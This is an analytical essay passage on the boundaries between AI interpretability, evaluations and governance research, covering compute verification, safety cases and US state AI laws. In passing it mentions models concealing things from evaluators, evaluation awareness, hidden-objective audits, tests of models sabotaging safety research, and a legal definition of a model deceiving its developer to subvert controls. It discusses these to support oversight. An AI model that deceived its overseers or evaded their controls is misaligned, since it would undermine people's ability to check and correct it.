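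Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on a different kind of model.

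Gao thinks ambitious work can be measured too. The 2022 circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary contained more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 separate channels. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be simple in this way, so the result does not yet explain a model that anyone uses. He also says every existing interpretability method scores zero by the strictest measures he can think of.

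A commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is out of reach because a model absorbs so much of the world's detail, and that anything less is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach. A critic of the DeepMind announcement doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind researchers accept that undirected work might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but think too many people already choose it because they enjoy it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each of the two camps is right about something important but misses something else.

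The two sides of this dispute relate interpretability to evaluations differently. Gao's programme could succeed without any evaluator using it. Advocates of the DeepMind approach would judge interpretability research by its success on a test. They say their proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that they don't much care what anyone calls their team.

### A merger or a supply of tools?

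By the separability test, the boundary between interpretability and evaluations is real for much of the work. OpenAI can forecast common failures from simulated conversations without explaining the model's activations, and Gao's team can study small circuits without knowing how a model behaves in use. The two problems depend on each other when a model may be hiding something. Evaluators then need a way to detect or suppress what the model conceals, and interpretability researchers need behavioural tests, such as the symbol in Donnelly and colleagues' model or the hidden-objective audit, to find out whether their methods work.

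The transfer test also counts against a sharp boundary. Steering vectors and natural language autoencoders both came from interpretability, and both changed what evaluators concluded about real models. Some transfers failed. For example, sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple steering vector at suppressing awareness in Sonnet 4.5. But sparse autoencoders had also disappointed the people who built them, so their failure probably reflects a weakness of the tool rather than a difference between the problems.

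So far, evaluation seems to be borrowing tools from interpretability more than merging with it. Evaluators have mostly adopted simple methods that work without a full explanation of the model, and they still want to know how it will behave. But they need people who can tell when a steering vector has damaged a model or when an autoencoder's features don't correspond to anything in it, and for now most of those people are interpretability researchers.

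Limited access to models may keep interpretability and evaluations researchers apart even where their problems overlap. Steering a model or describing its activations requires its weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders. If evidence from inside the model becomes a normal part of safety testing, outside evaluators will often have to judge results that only the company could produce.

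## Governance and technical research

Technical research can establish facts about an AI system, but people still have to decide who must act on them. For example, no experiment can decide whether a company should have to give outside evaluators access to a model's weights, though a contract or a law could give them that access. Of the divisions within AI safety research, the one between governance and technical research therefore has the strongest initial case for following a real difference between problems.

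### A perfect method that nobody has to use

Suppose researchers discover a way to make any model honest, but it delays each new model by a month. Two companies each have an even chance of winning a $10 billion market. If only one company uses the method, its chance falls by five percentage points, which costs it $500 million on average. Both might be happy to use the method together, since the delays would cancel out, but neither wants to go first. More research on honesty wouldn't help, because the method already works. The companies need a binding agreement and a way to catch anyone who breaks it.

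The two kinds of problem also call for different skills. Someone who studies a model can repeat an experiment many times with one thing changed, while someone who studies a licensing law can observe only one legislature and a few companies, and those companies will look for ways around the law.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe drew a similar boundary in *AI Governance* (2018). He wrote that AI safety, by which he meant only technical work, concerns how people build AI, while governance concerns the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. In a footnote, he added that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work needed to make AI beneficial.

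His own agenda, however, includes some technical questions within governance. He divides governance into three clusters and compares them to planning a city. In this comparison, the technical landscape corresponds to constraints such as the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the conflicting aims of developers and residents, and ideal governance to the master plan. The first cluster includes measuring AI progress and estimating how hard it will be to make advanced systems safe. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, also includes the technical alignment problem among the things governance researchers need to map.

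### From an Oxford institute to a field

Dafoe wrote the agenda at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, finishing a first draft in July 2017 and a public version in August 2018. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said that the institute had long studied advanced AI and that almost a dozen people had recently come together to work on governance. This group became GovAI.

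The founders clearly shaped the subfield. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for people who prioritise them, including many effective altruists. He also thanked many technical researchers, among them Chris Olah, Jan Leike and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so both governance and technical researchers helped to set the boundary between their fields. But the subfield no longer depends on the institute where it began. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, three years before the institute closed, and according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) it is now an American non-profit with a British subsidiary.

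Better evidence for the history test comes from arms control. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of stations to detect secret nuclear tests. They could estimate how often an earthquake would look like an underground explosion, but not how many foreign inspectors a government should let in to check. By early 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests. People with no connection to Oxford or AI faced the same division between technical and political questions, and they needed scientists who could work on both.

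### Technical work for governments

AI governance now has researchers in a similar role to those scientists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This work can show that a problem needs a rule, help officials choose between rules, or make a rule enforceable. The paper groups the field's open problems by six capacities that a government or other overseer might want.

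| Capacity | Example of an open problem |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding the blind spots in a test of a model |
| Access | Letting outsiders study a model without letting them copy it |
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used |
| Security | Preventing the theft of a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning a legal principle into a technical standard |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Predicting future developments and their effects |

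The first four capacities each apply to four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other two apply to all the targets at once.

Reuel and colleagues say this work differs from AI safety research because it doesn't aim to make systems safer directly. This separates the two by purpose, but their purposes can overlap. In discussing assessment, for example, they ask how studying a model's internals could improve understanding of what it can do. The same experiment could count as interpretability, evaluation or governance, depending on why someone ran it. One co-author, David Bau, also helped write both joint surveys on mechanistic interpretability.

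Their reading guide sorts the problems by the reader's background into seven categories. These include cryptography, hardware engineering and machine learning theory, but not law or politics. By the method test, technical AI governance therefore belongs with technical research, and a division by method would split governance in two.

They also say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. For example, better verification tools can't settle which countries should have a say in international decisions about AI.

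### Checking a claim about computing power

Many proposed rules, and some actual laws, apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that claims to be below the limit has a reason to undercount, so somebody has to be able to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula for a cloud provider's customer:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

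Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation the total is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit. At 65 per cent it is about 1.01 × 10²⁶, just above it. An inspector who has counted every chip and checked every date could therefore still misjudge whether the developer exceeded the limit.

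An inspector can check the developer's account by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and records a digital fingerprint of each, which makes later changes detectable. The inspector picks some intervals at random and repeats the training done in them on computers that both sides trust. If the developer invented 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Reuel and colleagues list several obstacles, including randomness in training and the difficulty of building a cluster that both sides trust. Secure hardware inside the chips could instead sign a record of what they ran, but this needs better software and could slow the chips down.

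Repeating the declared work doesn't reveal work that the developer left out. To find that work, inspectors need compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors would add up all the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period. If the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden training run, none took place in that data centre. This comparison again depends on utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve as an open research problem.

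Even a perfect count of operations may not settle whether a developer broke the rule. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 7 × 10²⁵ operations on paper might actually use 1.05 × 10²⁶, which would cross the limit if the repeated operations count. An engineer can say which total is easier to measure, but a legislature or court has to decide which one the law refers to.

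Officials also have to decide how to handle measurement error. If measurements can be off by 10 per cent, an honest run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations could appear to break the rule. A stricter standard of proof would protect honest developers but let more cheats escape. Engineers can calculate how many false accusations and missed violations to expect, but they have no special authority to say which mistake is worse.

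Some of the hardest parts of verification involve people. A customer could split a training run between several cloud providers, so the providers would have to share information about their customers. A government could also hide a whole data centre from inspectors, who then couldn't install meters there. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose, three use hardware and three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think it will probably remain possible to evade the hardware layers until research advances substantially, whereas the other three could offer some assurance with little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on the layers that use people.

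### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for each offshore installation. The operator makes the argument, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. In 2024, researchers at GovAI and the British AI institute published a template for AI safety cases arguing that a model is not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks.

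An invented case about biological weapons shows why such a document needs both kinds of research. A company might estimate the extra risk from its model as

extra attacks per year = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × extra chance of success

Suppose 20 people a year would try to use the model for an attack, 5 per cent of them would get past its safeguards, and the model's help would raise their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The result is 0.001 extra successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years. The estimate of the number of attempts has to come from people who study terrorism and crime. Security testers can estimate how well the safeguards work, and evaluators and biologists can estimate how much the model helps.

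If the government will accept only one extra attack every ten thousand years, the company has to reduce the risk tenfold. Engineers could make the safeguards ten times harder to get past, or the company could check its customers' identities, which might cut the attempts from 20 to two. In this calculation the technical measure and the institutional one are interchangeable, so whoever writes the safety case has to understand both. But the calculation doesn't show that one attack in ten thousand years is the right limit. Real estimates would also be far less certain, and the most determined attackers would probably be the best at getting past safeguards.

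The value of a safety case also depends on who checks it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the case was full of errors and that the people involved had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe. An official who can't judge the technical evidence could easily accept a flawed safety case for an AI system.

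### What three states require

The first American state laws on advanced AI require less of developers than a safety case would. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The strictest duties in all three laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

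| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework and transparency reports | The same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Test | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Whatever the company's own framework promises |
| Have audited | Nothing | Nothing | Compliance with the framework and publication duties, every year from 2028 |
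| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

The California figure of 15 days comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The testing row is the most surprising. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then follow that description. The section doesn't specify a test or a maximum score. Each report must also state how far third-party evaluators took part, but a developer could apparently report that none did. The Illinois requirements are worded almost identically, but they also call for machine-readable summaries so that others can verify claims about the model more easily.

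These laws give a legal role to some research areas but not others. Both mention third-party evaluators, cybersecurity and internal governance, but neither mentions interpretability, which an Illinois regulator may need. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines critical safety incidents to include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Someone will therefore have to decide whether a model was deceiving its developer or had made a mistake, and the model's behaviour alone may not be enough to tell.

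The Illinois audit combines the two kinds of expertise more explicitly. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with technical experts on the safety of advanced models. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, may accept a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and may not have a financial interest in the developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification.

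But the auditor checks whether the company complied, not whether its models are safe. If a company promises extra protection for models that score above 80 on some test, the auditor can check whether it ran the test and kept the promise, but the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the threshold should have been 40. AI evaluators are still writing the kind of auditing standards that accountants have long had. Abbott's account of how professions compete suggests that each group will describe the new audits as work for its own members.

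The differences between the states' laws owe more to bargaining than to research. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, and that legislators dropped them to satisfy opponents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final version also omits them. The similarities are also weak evidence of a real difference between problems, because the states copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York amended its law to match California's.

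The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum fine in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the company in the earlier example had promised to use the honesty method and then skipped it, a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of what it gained. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might cost it much more.

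### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Governments also draw boundaries when they name institutes. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to concentrate on similar national security risks and assess foreign AI systems.

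In Britain, the label seems to have changed more than the research. The renamed institute started a large funding programme for alignment research in July 2025, and it also produced Souly and colleagues' tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. Few people outside the field would call either of these security work. The bigger change was to the field's boundaries, because the government had now said that bias was a subject for others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had already criticised researchers for treating bias that way.

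The American institute's priorities changed more visibly. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, comparing them with American models on performance, security and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. But it still used benchmarks and simulated attacks, as evaluators had before. A government can change which models its researchers test and which harms they look for without changing how a good test works. Both institutes do some work in private, so their publications may give a misleading picture of how much changed.

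### A border that people cross

Someone who believes in the boundary between governance and technical research could accept all of this and still believe in it, since a person who translates between French and German doesn't show that they are one language. On this view, technical AI governance is a trading zone between two distinct fields, and the need for specialists who can work in both is evidence of how different the fields are.

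The separability test largely supports this objection. Researchers could solve alignment, but governments might still fail to make anyone use the solution. Governments could also agree to stop building the most advanced systems while alignment stayed unsolved, which is roughly what MIRI hoped for when it moved to policy. Governance depends on technical facts, but often only in summary. Dafoe asks, for example, whether preventing catastrophic risks would add 1–10 per cent to the cost of a system, 10–100 per cent, or more. The answer could determine whether ordinary regulation is enough or governments need something more drastic. A policy researcher could use that figure without knowing how the safety method worked.

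Verification is an exception, because a summary isn't enough there. A negotiator who proposes a limit on training has to know whether inspectors could detect a violation, and an engineer who designs the detector has to know what the other government would let inspectors see. Each answer changes the other, so the negotiator and the engineer have to work together.

The method test gives the objection less support. Governance includes both legal argument and experiments on chips, which have very different standards of proof. The contrast between people, who respond to rules, and artefacts, which don't, is also weaker than it used to be. Regulators have to expect companies to look good on a test without being safe, and evaluators now have to expect much the same of models.

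There is probably a real division between problems here, but it separates questions of fact from questions of authority, and the governance and technical communities don't divide along it. For example, a chip designer who works on verification is trained as an engineer, but her work serves governance. A funder who sorts proposals by the current labels might send hers to a panel of policy experts who couldn't tell whether the chip would work.
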